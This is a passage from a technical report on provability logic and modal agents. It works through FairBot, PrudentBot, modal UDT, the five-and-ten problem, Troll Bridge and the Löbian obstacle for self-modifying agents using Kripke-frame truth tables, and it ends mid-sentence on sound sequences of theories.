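| **p, PrudentBot cooperates** | true | true | true | true |

Once the second search succeeds, all that remains is p ↔ □p, the equation of a Henkin sentence.

**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot cooperates with both PrudentBot and DefectBot, so ¬□⊥ → ¬z becomes ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which simplifies to □⊥. PrudentBot's move is then □⊤ ∧ □□⊥, which simplifies to □□⊥.

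| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬□⊥ → ¬z | true | false | false | false |
| **PrudentBot cooperates** | true | true | false | false |

PrudentBot defects and gets its 3 points. The entries in the row for its defection are true from 2 onwards, so PA+2 proves that it defects and PA+1 does not.

None of these calculations cites Löb's theorem, because it already holds in the frame, where each number has access only to smaller numbers and so never to itself. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* applies the same approach to agents built on Payor's lemma.

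Tables are also useful for catching algebra mistakes. Arbital's article analyzes a match between FairBot and an agent that cooperates *unless* PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The article correctly reduces that agent's move to a formula equivalent to ¬□□⊥, but then calls the formula false. The formula's row in the table is false, false, true, true, so the formula is true. The agent therefore cooperates, and FairBot defects because PA cannot prove that the agent cooperates.

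### When the second search uses only PA

Barasz and colleagues warn that PrudentBot loses the ability to cooperate with itself if both searches use the same system. To check this, we can replace the second search with □¬[Z(DB)] and repeat the agent's match against itself. Its move against DefectBot, z, is still □⊥, and the new equation is p ↔ □p ∧ □¬z.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | true | false | false | false |
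| ¬z | false | true | true | true |
| □¬z | true | false | false | false |
| **p, the weakened PrudentBot cooperates** | true | false | false | false |

The single "false" in the second row causes the failure. The agent defects against DefectBot, but only because a search for a proof of ⊥ fails, and PA cannot prove that any such search fails. In PA+1 the antecedent ¬□⊥ excludes column 0, the only problematic column. The weakened agent also fails to cooperate with FairBot, since FairBot's move against DefectBot has the same row.

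The forum thread *Is there only one FairBot?* discusses whether FairBot is, up to equivalence, the only rank-0 modal agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. One reply reports that it is, if formulas may not nest boxes. With nesting there are others, and the simplest is the agent with the formula □□[Z(X)]. This agent cooperates with itself, and applying the soundness of PA twice shows that it is unexploitable.

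PrudentBot nevertheless defects against this agent. The agent's move against DefectBot is □□⊥, which is still true at 1, so ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥ fails at 1 and PrudentBot's second search finds no proof. If that search used PA+2, it would succeed and the two would cooperate. Barasz and colleagues remark more generally that using a much stronger system for the second search lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. Against CooperateBot, a PrudentBot that uses PA+n in its second search has the move □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, which is false for every n, so it still defects.

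### What the theorems rest on

Barasz and colleagues prove in ten numbered results that the procedure is correct. They take the facts about GL from Per Lindström's 1996 survey of provability logic.

| Result | Content | What its proof cites |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | GL is arithmetically sound | Lindström |
| 4.2 | Modal fixed points exist | Lindström |
| 4.3 | Modal fixed points are unique | Lindström |
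| 4.4 | Sentences of arithmetic that solve the same modal equation are provably equivalent | 4.1, 4.3, D1 |
| 4.5 | Replacing sentences in a modal formula with provably equivalent ones gives a provably equivalent result | Lindström's substitution lemma, 4.1 |
| 4.6 | An agent that also searches for proofs about its own move is still a modal agent | 4.1, 4.2, 4.4, 4.5 |
| 4.7 | A modal agent's move against another is equivalent to a closed modal formula | 4.2, 4.4, 4.5 |
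| 4.8 | Modal agents treat opponents that provably behave alike in the same way | 4.5 |
| 4.9 | CliqueBot is not a modal agent | 4.8 |
| 4.10 | If PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, PA proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot | 4.5, D1 |

Solovay's completeness theorem does not appear in the last column because we solve each equation in GL, and arithmetical soundness then carries the solution over to PA. Sevilla Molina likewise lists results about fixed points among the applications of soundness. Arbital's article credits Solovay's theorem with letting us read □ as "PA proves", but soundness, the easy half of the correspondence, is enough for computing a match.

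*A primer on provability logic*, written for people working on modal agents, uses Solovay's completeness theorem. It recommends showing that GL proves something by showing that PA proves every instance, so the reader doesn't have to memorise GL's axioms. One of its examples is the rule that infers A from □A → A, where completeness is convenient but unnecessary because GL yields the rule directly.

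Theorem 4.6 applies to two agents from the literature on Payor's lemma. Payor's agent cooperates exactly if PA proves □A → B, where A is its own cooperation and B its opponent's, and CIMCIC cooperates exactly if PA proves A → B. The equations are therefore A ↔ □(□A → B) and A ↔ □(A → B). Each has a single box on the right, so replacing A with ⊤ inside the box solves it, and both solutions are □B. With the ordinary provability formula, both agents therefore have FairBot's formula and play as FairBot does against every modal agent. *Is there only one FairBot?* points this out for Payor's agent. The equivalence depends on Löb's theorem, so it can fail for proof searches such as RosserBot's, where the differences between these designs still matter.

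Theorem 4.10 shows why PrudentBot consults DefectBot. Let X be a rank-0 agent with formula φ(p). Against CooperateBot, its move is φ(⊤). Suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. By D1, PA also proves that there is such a proof, and hence that FairBot cooperates. X's move against FairBot is therefore also φ(⊤), so without consulting a third party, X cannot distinguish the two opponents.

A later design seems at first to get round this. *Yet More Modal Combat* describes an agent that refers only to the match it is in, cooperates with itself and with some FairBots, and defects against CooperateBot. It works with a weak and a strong proof system. A simple agent along these lines cooperates exactly if PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates and PA does not:

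[X(Z)] ↔ □(¬□⊥ → [Z(X)]) ∧ ¬□[Z(X)].

X defects against CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. Against itself, X has the row false, true, true, true, and cooperates. This is consistent with Theorem 4.10, because X and the ordinary FairBot defect against each other. FairBot would cooperate only if PA proved that X cooperates, and if PA proved that, X would have to cooperate with CooperateBot too.

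### Claims about every opponent

In a match between two given modal agents, their definitions determine every move. "FairBot is unexploitable" is a claim about *all* opponents, including ones that are not modal agents, so no definition fixes the opponent's moves and they have to remain free letters. Solovay's theorem is useful in this case. The derivation that follows is original to this report.

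Let X be a modal agent that consults Y₁, …, Yₙ. Let the modal formula A(p, q₁, …, qₙ) express a claim about X and an arbitrary opponent Z, where p stands for [Z(X)] and qᵢ for [Z(Yᵢ)]. X's move needs no letter because φ expresses it in terms of p and q₁, …, qₙ.

If GL proves A, then by arithmetical soundness PA proves the claim for every Z.

If GL does not prove A, Solovay's theorem supplies sentences σ, τ₁, …, τₙ for which PA does not prove A(σ, τ₁, …, τₙ). We can build them into an opponent. Let Z(x) be the formula

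(x = ⌜X⌝ ∧ σ) ∨ (x = ⌜Y₁⌝ ∧ τ₁) ∨ … ∨ (x = ⌜Yₙ⌝ ∧ τₙ).

This agent looks up its opponent's code in a short list and acts on the sentence listed with it. PA proves that [Z(X)] is equivalent to σ and that each [Z(Yᵢ)] is equivalent to τᵢ, so PA does not prove the claim for this Z.

PA therefore proves a claim of this form for every opponent exactly when GL proves it with the letters left free. By Solovay's other theorem, the claim is *true* for every opponent exactly when S proves it.

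For FairBot the claim is □z → z, where z is "the opponent cooperates with FairBot". It is an axiom of S, so it is true whoever the opponent is. GL does not prove it, because it fails at a dead end where z is false. Applied to the tree consisting of that one world, Solovay's construction replaces z with ⊥, since z holds at no world of the tree. The resulting opponent, like DefectBot, never cooperates with FairBot.

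Adding consistency axioms does not fix this. For any n, there is an agent that ignores its opponent and cooperates exactly if □ⁿ⊥ is true. Against this agent, the claim becomes □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, which is false at n and true everywhere else. PA+(n+1) proves that the agent does not exploit FairBot, but PA+n does not prove this. So no theory in the tower proves the claim for every opponent.

PrudentBot gives a second example. It never cooperates with an agent that cooperates with DefectBot, or in symbols,

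□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) → ¬q.

S proves this, but GL does not. A dead end where p and q are both true is a countermodel, and Solovay's construction turns q into a sentence equivalent to □⊥. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds, and PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

In both examples the opponent's moves are equivalent to closed formulas, so a search through modal opponents would have found a counterexample, but for some false claims it would not. Let p be "Z cooperates with FairBot" and q be "Z cooperates with DefectBot", and let the claim be the linearity axiom, □(□p → q) ∨ □(□q ∧ q → p). If Z is a modal agent, its moves against FairBot and DefectBot are equivalent to closed formulas by Theorem 4.7, and the axiom becomes a theorem of GL. PA therefore proves the claim for every modal opponent. Now let Z defect against FairBot and cooperate with DefectBot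 exactly if S₃ is true, where S₃ is the sentence for one of the two dead ends in Solovay's three-world example. The claim is false for this Z, but testing against modal opponents would never reveal the exception.

### Why there is no best modal agent

No agent does as well as possible against every opponent, since an opponent can cooperate with everyone except that agent. Barasz and colleagues ask whether PrudentBot is at least optimal among *modal* agents, which cannot single out an agent by its source code. They describe three obstacles.

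TrollBot cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but not with any unexploitable agent. Arbital leaves as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly if □⊥ is true, so it cooperates with itself exactly if □□⊥ is true. That formula is false, so TrollBot defects against itself.

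The problem arises for any two modal agents X and Y that act differently against some modal agent W. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. Then for some n, PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. Consider a new agent that cooperates only when it finds such a proof about its opponent. It cooperates with X and defects against Y. If instead Y cooperates with W and X defects, an agent that looks for proofs of defection still cooperates with X and defects against Y. So for either of the two, some modal opponent cooperates with it and defects against the other.

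**JustBot** cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program that recognises FairBot's code, cooperates with it and defects against everyone else will exploit JustBot. But JustBot provably acts as FairBot does towards every opponent, so by Theorem 4.8 modal agents treat the two alike, and none of them exploits JustBot. Any standard based only on results against modal agents will therefore rate JustBot as highly as FairBot, even though JustBot can be exploited and FairBot can't.

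**WaitFairBot** is a family of agents, one for each number K. Writing W for the agent with number K,

[W(X)] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(W)]).

W cooperates if PA+K proves that X does, but the extra conjunct ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ keeps PA+K from proving that W cooperates. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with W once K is large enough. They leave out the proof because it was too long, but the table gives a short one:

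1. The conjunct ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ makes W's move false at worlds 0 to K, whoever its opponent is. DefectBot's move is false there too.
2. X's move at a world depends only on what its opponent does at smaller worlds. So X's moves against W and against DefectBot agree up to world K + 1.
3. X defects against DefectBot, so that row is false from some world n onwards. If K ≥ n, X's move against W is false at world K.
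4. At world K, ¬□ᴷ⊥ is true, so the implication inside W's box fails there. The box therefore fails at every larger world.
5. W's move is false everywhere, and W defects.

For any particular K, a FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) is unexploitable and does cooperate with W. But the same FairBot fails to cooperate with W when K is larger. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot likewise fails once K is large enough.

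Another obstacle appears in the column for world 0, where every boxed formula is true. A modal agent's move has the same value there whoever the opponent is, so PA never proves both that the agent cooperates with one modal opponent and that it defects against another. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates, and we can define a contrary agent that cooperates with X only if PA proves that X defects. CooperateBot gets FairBot to cooperate, and DefectBot gets the contrary agent to cooperate, but no modal agent gets both to cooperate.

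That opponent acts on a prediction of X's move. The results are better for a single agent in an environment that only runs it. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal UDT, an agent that chooses by proving consequences of its actions, does at least as well on such a problem as any other modal agent, provided its proof system is strong enough to prove what the other agent does and what payoff that agent gets.

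PrudentBot does not dominate FairBot, although Arbital's article says it does. FairBot gets 2 points against the agent with the formula □□[Z(X)], because the two cooperate, while PrudentBot gets only 1, because it and this agent defect against each other. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out a weaker property: FairBot against PrudentBot is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching agents alone, and they cannot both gain by switching together. Neither can get 3 points, because the opponent is unexploitable, and no outcome gives both more than 2. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium.

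Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot or a JustBot in practice. They think PrudentBot is in some sense good enough, though they know of no elegant way to make that precise. They also suggest going slightly beyond the modal framework, for example by letting agents quantify over other agents, so that an agent could demand a proof that its opponent is unexploitable. A commenter on Arbital's article is more pessimistic, thinks the evidence points away from any deeply useful notion of optimality here, and has moved to logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

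### Checking matches by computer

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the paper, wrote a program that computes what modal agents do to each other. According to *A primer on provability logic*, it was efficient enough to verify the paper's examples, even though deciding provability in GL is PSPACE-complete in general. Critch and colleagues describe it as a Haskell implementation based on Kripke models that can run tournaments among dozens of agents. They would like a version that also reports how long a proof each search needs, which a table cannot show.

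A program of this kind computes particular matches, but the ten theorems, and any claim about all opponents, need a proof. ModalAgents is part of A. M. Berns's Lean library *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026). Duclaux and colleagues, who cite it as the closest earlier work to their own Lean development, report that it mechanizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with unbounded provability. It does not include proof lengths or an evaluator for running programs, so its results apply to the idealised agents and do not show how a FairBot or PrudentBot with a limited search would behave.

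## Checking agents that prove consequences of their own actions

FairBot and PrudentBot search for proofs about what an opponent does, but a program can also search for proofs about itself. For each possible action a, it looks for a proof of "if I take a, I get u", then takes the action with the highest u. Vladimir Slepnev, Vladimir Nesov and others developed such agents in posts on LessWrong between about 2010 and 2012. They wanted a precise version of updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should consider what the world would be like for each output its program might give.

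The agent and its world are both fixed programs, so the agent takes one particular action, and it is logically impossible for the same program to take a different one. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call questions about the other actions "counterpossibles" and consider proof search as one way to answer them. But if the agent does not take *a*, the implication "if I take *a*, I get *u*" is true for every *u*.

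Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (December 2011) uses Newcomb's problem as its example. A predictor puts 1,000,000 in one box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Another box always contains 1,000. The world program U runs the agent's program A once to make the prediction and again to compute the payoff. A = 1 means taking one box, and A = 2 means taking both. PA proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000 from U's code alone. An agent that acts on these two results takes one box, but PA may prove other results too.

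### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either 5 or 10, and it gets what it takes. Let s be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

Suppose the agent takes 5 if it finds a proof of s, and takes 10 otherwise. This seems reasonable, because s recommends taking 5.

| Line | PA proves | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 5 → U = 5 | the world's code |
| 2 | □s → A = 5 | the agent's code |
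| 3 | A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0) | logic, since A has only one value |
| 4 | □s → s | logic, from 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | s | **Löb's theorem**, from 4 |

So the agent finds a proof of s and takes 5. PA has proved nothing false, because the agent does not take 10 and the claim about taking 10 is therefore vacuously true. Proofs like this are called spurious.

The argument assumes neither soundness nor consistency. U is never 0, so the second half of s holds exactly when the agent does not take 10, and s is equivalent to A = 5. The agent's code then gives A = 5 ↔ □(A = 5), so "the agent takes 5" is a Henkin sentence. FairBot cooperates with itself because the same equivalence holds for its cooperation.

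The argument does assume line 2, that a proof of s settles the agent's choice. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, directly from the world's code. An agent that acts on the first comparison it finds will take 10 if it finds this result before s. An agent that collects all provable results and picks the highest payoff also violates line 2, because even with a proof of s it would still find that A = 10 → U = 10.

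According to Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (March 2012), Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out the problem. In Slepnev's example, an agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and obeys if it is a valid proof that some action is best. A malicious program can search indefinitely for one particular spurious proof. If the spurious claim is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent obeys, and the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, the claim is therefore provable, so checking that each proof is valid does not protect the agent.

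### Repairs and what they assume

Slepnev's 2011 agent has an extra step at the start, known as "playing chicken with the universe":

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011 and phrased it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". To see how it helps in Newcomb's problem, suppose PA proved A = 1 → U = 42. Since PA also proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000, it would prove A ≠ 1. The agent would then take action 1 in the first step, making A ≠ 1 false. If PA is sound, it can't prove a falsehood, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs.

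Slepnev's post originally concluded that PA would be *inconsistent*, and a reader corrected this to *unsound*. We can find the exact requirement with a table. Suppose the agent checks action 1 first. It takes one box if PA proves A ≠ 1, or if PA does not prove A ≠ 2:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(A ≠ 1) | true | false | false | false |
| □(A ≠ 2) | true | true | false | false |
| **A = 1, the agent takes one box** | true | false | true | true |

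The agent takes one box, and PA+2 proves this, but PA and PA+1 do not. The argument assumes that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, which is a stronger condition than consistency and a weaker one than Σ1-soundness. An agent that searches in Θ, the consistent theory with the false axiom □⊥, takes both boxes. Θ proves that step 1 makes the agent take action 1, so it proves A ≠ 2, and when the agent finds that proof it takes action 2. With more actions the argument needs a stronger assumption, but Σ1-soundness is always enough.

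The halting oracle in Slepnev's title lets the agent find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. An earlier formalization searched for proofs only up to a fixed length, which Slepnev disliked because nothing in the world program determines that length. The oracle alone does not prevent spurious proofs, because the five-and-ten argument also works for an agent with an oracle.

Another repair is to fix the order of the search. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the agent can start with the best one and ask, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that the action leads to it. It then moves on to the next-best outcome, and takes the first action for which it gets a "yes". In the five-and-ten problem, suppose it first asks about A = 5 → U = 10. Since U = 10 only if the agent takes 10, this gives

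A = 5 ↔ □(A ≠ 5),

and the solution is □⊥. So the agent takes 10 if PA is consistent. This search order plays chicken implicitly. If PA proved that the agent would not take 5, it would also prove that taking 5 leads to the best outcome, and the agent would take 5.

Benson-Tilsen, in *UDT with known search order* (2014), concludes that for a class of simple agents that know the order of their own search, using the chicken rule is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour. The reason is again Löb's theorem. Suppose that whenever PA proves A ≠ a, the agent does something other than a, and that PA can verify this from the agent's code. Then PA proves □(A ≠ a) → A ≠ a, and therefore A ≠ a. The agent never takes a, even when a would yield the highest utility.

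A reader of Slepnev's post suggested ignoring an implication if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first half. Slepnev replied that this criterion can fall into a Löbian trap too, because one can adjust the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee would depend on how the system lists its proofs.

### Modal UDT and its optimality result

Slepnev later proposed rewriting the agent in provability logic, and Fallenstein developed the result, modal UDT. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation. The world's code gives a modal formula for each outcome in terms of the agent's action. For each action, the agent's code gives a formula in which every letter is inside a box, because the agent cannot run the world that contains it and can only prove things about that world. The fixed-point theorem turns both sets of formulas into closed formulas,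 whose truth we can compute with a table.

The version of modal UDT that searches best-first does at least as well as any other modal agent if its proof system is strong enough and the world only runs the agent. This theorem covers every "fair" problem, meaning one where GL proves that agents that take the same action get the same outcome. A problem is fair whenever the formula for the world mentions the agent's action only outside boxes.

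The proof in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with an arbitrary rival T:

1. Choose a sound extension of PA that proves that T takes action i and gets outcome j.
2. Since the problem is fair, the extension also proves "if I take i, I get j" for modal UDT.
3. Modal UDT's search therefore stops at this result, or at an earlier one with an outcome at least as good.
4. Because the extension is sound, modal UDT really gets the outcome it has proved.

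PA+n is always a suitable extension for large enough n, because a closed formula's row in the table eventually stops changing. According to a comment on the post, Fallenstein verified that the theorem should also hold for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

This proof uses fixed points, arithmetical soundness, and the soundness of the extended theory, but not Solovay's theorem. *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses the fact that PA and GL prove the same closed formulas, but this follows from the table for closed formulas and doesn't require Solovay's theorem.

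The theorem also compares modal UDT only with other agents. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that this is different from asking whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently, which is closer to the question the agent itself tries to answer.

### Problems built to defeat it

For every decision theory there is a fair problem on which it does badly. The LessWrong user drnickbone gave the argument in words, and Fallenstein formalized it. In the "evil" problem for modal UDT, an agent gets the better of two prizes if it does the opposite of what modal UDT would do in the same problem, and the worse prize if it does the same as modal UDT. The problem is fair because the comparison is always with modal UDT, whichever agent is playing.

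Modal UDT can only get the worse prize. Let a be "modal UDT takes action 1". It takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to the better prize, which here amounts to □¬a. Otherwise it takes action 2 if PA proves the same about action 2, which amounts to □a. If neither search succeeds, it moves on to the worse prize and takes action 1. So

a ↔ □¬a ∨ ¬□a.

This is the equation of the agent in Newcomb's problem, with the row true, false, true, true. Modal UDT takes action 1, and PA+2 proves that it does. A version of modal UDT that searches in PA+2 can therefore prove that action 2 wins the better prize, so it takes action 2. But that version has an evil problem of its own. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which guarantees a strong enough system for each problem but not a single system for all of them.

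If the world searches for proofs of what the current player will do, the problem may not be fair, and the theorem no longer applies. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* considers an "escalating" version of modal UDT whose nth search uses PA+n, so later searches can rely on the consistency of the earlier systems. Even this version does worse than an agent that always takes the same action in some worlds that predict the agent.

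### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem devised by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge and get 10, or stay and get 0. But if it crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The analysis below uses the simple agent from Eisenstat's *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, which crosses if and only if PA proves that crossing gives 10.

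Let c be "the agent crosses" and let B be c → U = −10.

| Line | PA proves | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c ↔ □(c → U = 10) | the agent's code |
| 2 | c ∧ □B → □¬c | D1 and D2, from 1, since U has only one value |
| 3 | c → □c | D1, D2 and D3, from 1 |
| 4 | c ∧ □B → □⊥ | D1 and D2, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | c ∧ □⊥ → U = −10 | the troll's code |
| 6 | □B → B | logic, from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | B | **Löb's theorem**, from 6 |

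So PA proves that the bridge will blow up if the agent crosses. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing gives 10, and the agent stays where it is.

Demski's version of the proof applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this is invalid in general, because the theorem requires PA to prove □φ → φ without any assumptions. The table avoids this problem by making c part of B.

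GL gives the same result more quickly. The agent gets 10 exactly if it crosses and PA is consistent, so line 1 becomes c ↔ □(c → ¬□⊥). Replacing c with ⊤ inside the box gives □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥, so the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent.

### Is it a mistake not to cross?

Demski accepts a proof-based agent's decision to stay put, because it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, but he objects to its reasoning. He thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. Eisenstat also argues that the explosion is not really a consequence of crossing, even though PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up.

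Several commenters defend the agent. They argue that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe, that such a proof would establish PA's consistency, and that only an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency. The equivalence c ↔ □⊥ supports them. Another commenter replies that this inference is right for someone watching the agent, but that an agent making a decision should consider only what its action would cause.

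Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would fail to finish the attack, and that the sacrifice is therefore a mistake. In the discussion, Demski concedes that the proof-based agent may not be reasoning in a circle like this, and he puts more weight on a probabilistic version.

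I think the concession is right. The logical version of Troll Bridge is a fair problem, so the optimality theorem applies to it. An agent that searches in PA+1 proves that crossing gives 10, so it crosses. A troll that tests the consistency of PA+1 would stop this agent too, but then the problem resembles the evil problems, where each proof system fails on a problem that a stronger system solves.

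The probabilistic version is harder to defend. In this version, the agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, or stays put if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Its probabilities are consistent with the proof, so it cannot have crossed for the expected payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the bridge blows up and crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent's logic proves that crossing gives −10, so the agent does not cross. It would also refuse if the explosion gave −0.000001 instead of −10, however confident it was in its own logic. The optimality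 theorem does not apply here because the troll reacts to the agent's reasons as well as its action.

One reply is that a realistic agent has not seen every proof and could cross because the odds look good. Demski answers that the Löbian proof is short, and that the agent will stop crossing once it finds that proof. He states without proof that an agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time and then stop. A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning, however, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

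Another commenter proposed letting the agent abandon harmful lines of thought. Demski objects that the agent may find the short proof before it decides to stop thinking, and that an agent that stops early will often stop at bad conclusions. He prefers to have agents learn the consequences of their actions from experience, such as crossing many similar bridges. The agent's expectations can then conflict with what its own logic implies, which he accepts as a sacrifice needed to cross the bridge.

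In both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, Löb's theorem produces the failure by turning "if this were provable, it would be true" into a proof of the statement itself. The same step makes two FairBots cooperate. Replacing the proof search with one like RosserBot's, for which Löb's theorem fails, would remove the guarantee that the five-and-ten agent takes 5, but also the guarantee that two copies of FairBot cooperate.

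## Checking agents that must trust their successors

The agents in the five-and-ten problem and at Troll Bridge reason only about their own next action. An agent that builds another agent, or rewrites itself, also has to reason about its successor's choices. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only if it finds a proof, in some theory T, that the action serves its goal. They asked whether it can approve a successor that follows the same rule. If it can, the successor can approve a successor of its own, and the design repeats like tiles across a floor.

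The successor's individual actions are hard for the parent to foresee, because a main reason to build a successor is that it will know more or think faster. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to rely on general facts about the successor's rule. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

Write b for "the successor takes action b" and G for the goal. From the successor's code, T proves that if the successor takes b, then □(b → G). To conclude that G will hold, the parent needs

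□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that the successor might take. This is reflection for the sentence b → G, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves b → G. So the parent would have to prove in advance that every action open to its successor is good, including those that the successor's rule is there to exclude. This is the Löbian obstacle.

### A vase on a shelf

Suppose the goal V is that a vase survives, and the successor's job is to clean the shelf the vase stands on. The successor can dust around the vase or sweep everything off the shelf, which would break the vase. Sweeping is quicker, so the successor sweeps if and only if it finds a PA proof that sweeping leaves the vase intact. Let s be the statement "the successor sweeps".

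| Line | PA proves | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V ↔ ¬s | only sweeping breaks the vase |
| 2 | s ↔ □(s → V) | the successor's code |
| 3 | (s → V) ↔ V | logic, from 1 |
| 4 | s ↔ □V | D1 and D2, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | V ↔ ¬□V | logic, from 1 and 4 |

"The vase survives" (V) is therefore a Gödel sentence, true but unprovable in PA if PA is consistent. The successor is safe, but a parent that searches for proofs in PA never approves it. A parent that searches in PA+1 does, because V is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, which PA+1 proves.

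The agents' theory T would be inconsistent if it included the missing axiom, □V → V, where □ now stands for provability in T. With line 5, this axiom implies ¬□V and therefore V, so the successor would find that proof and sweep.

Replacing the successor's proof search with Rosser's does not help either. Suppose the search uses any formula that satisfies D1. If PA proved V, it would prove s → V, and by D1 it would prove that the search accepts this sentence. PA would then prove s, and therefore ¬V. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove V. This argument does not use D2 or D3.

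### Agents with a fallback policy

The obstacle also affects agents that compare expected utilities. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that the designers do not fully trust. The component suggests an action and a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise follows the fallback policy.

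Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent has to make that argument inside T, which requires reflection for the successor's theory. If both use T, Löb's theorem implies that T already proves that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, and the fallback would then be the worst possible policy.

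Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code once it proves that the rewrite is beneficial, has the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares find another. If the machine doesn't rewrite itself, it continues as a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that its theory is consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that, left unchanged, it would use a contradiction to "verify" the best possible policy, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

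### The procrastination paradox

A theory that trusted itself would also justify bad decisions. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, and the agent never presses the button.

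This is the vase problem again. Let p be "the button gets pressed", and suppose the agent waits if and only if it can prove that waiting leads to p. Since its situation never changes, it either presses at once or waits forever. So p ↔ ¬□p, which is line 5 with p in place of V. An agent that uses a consistent theory finds no proof and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC, the standard theory of sets, solves the procrastination paradox. A way around the obstacle should not bring the paradox back.

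### Successors in weaker theories

A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with reflection for everything provable in Tₙ. If PA is sound, all these theories are too. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes reflection for T₆ and Löb's theorem only rules out a consistent theory proving reflection for itself. But each generation must use a theory one level lower than its parent's, and an agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor by this argument. Fallenstein and Soares, who start from ZFC, consider this solution unsatisfactory.

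Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided the countdown with an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves reflection for the next. These theories can be consistent, but they are unsound. In the button example, the agent at step n uses the nth theory and waits whenever it can justify waiting. Its theory proves that the next agent will either press the button or wait because the next theory proves that the button gets pressed. By reflection, the nth theory proves that the button gets pressed in either case, so the agent waits. Every agent therefore waits, and every theory proves the false sentence "the button gets pressed". This need not lead to a contradiction, because no finite period of waiting refutes the claim that someone will eventually press the button.

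A sound infinite sequence exists if the theories trust each other less. It comes from joint work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, which Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, wrote up. Let Uₙ be PA with one extra axiom:

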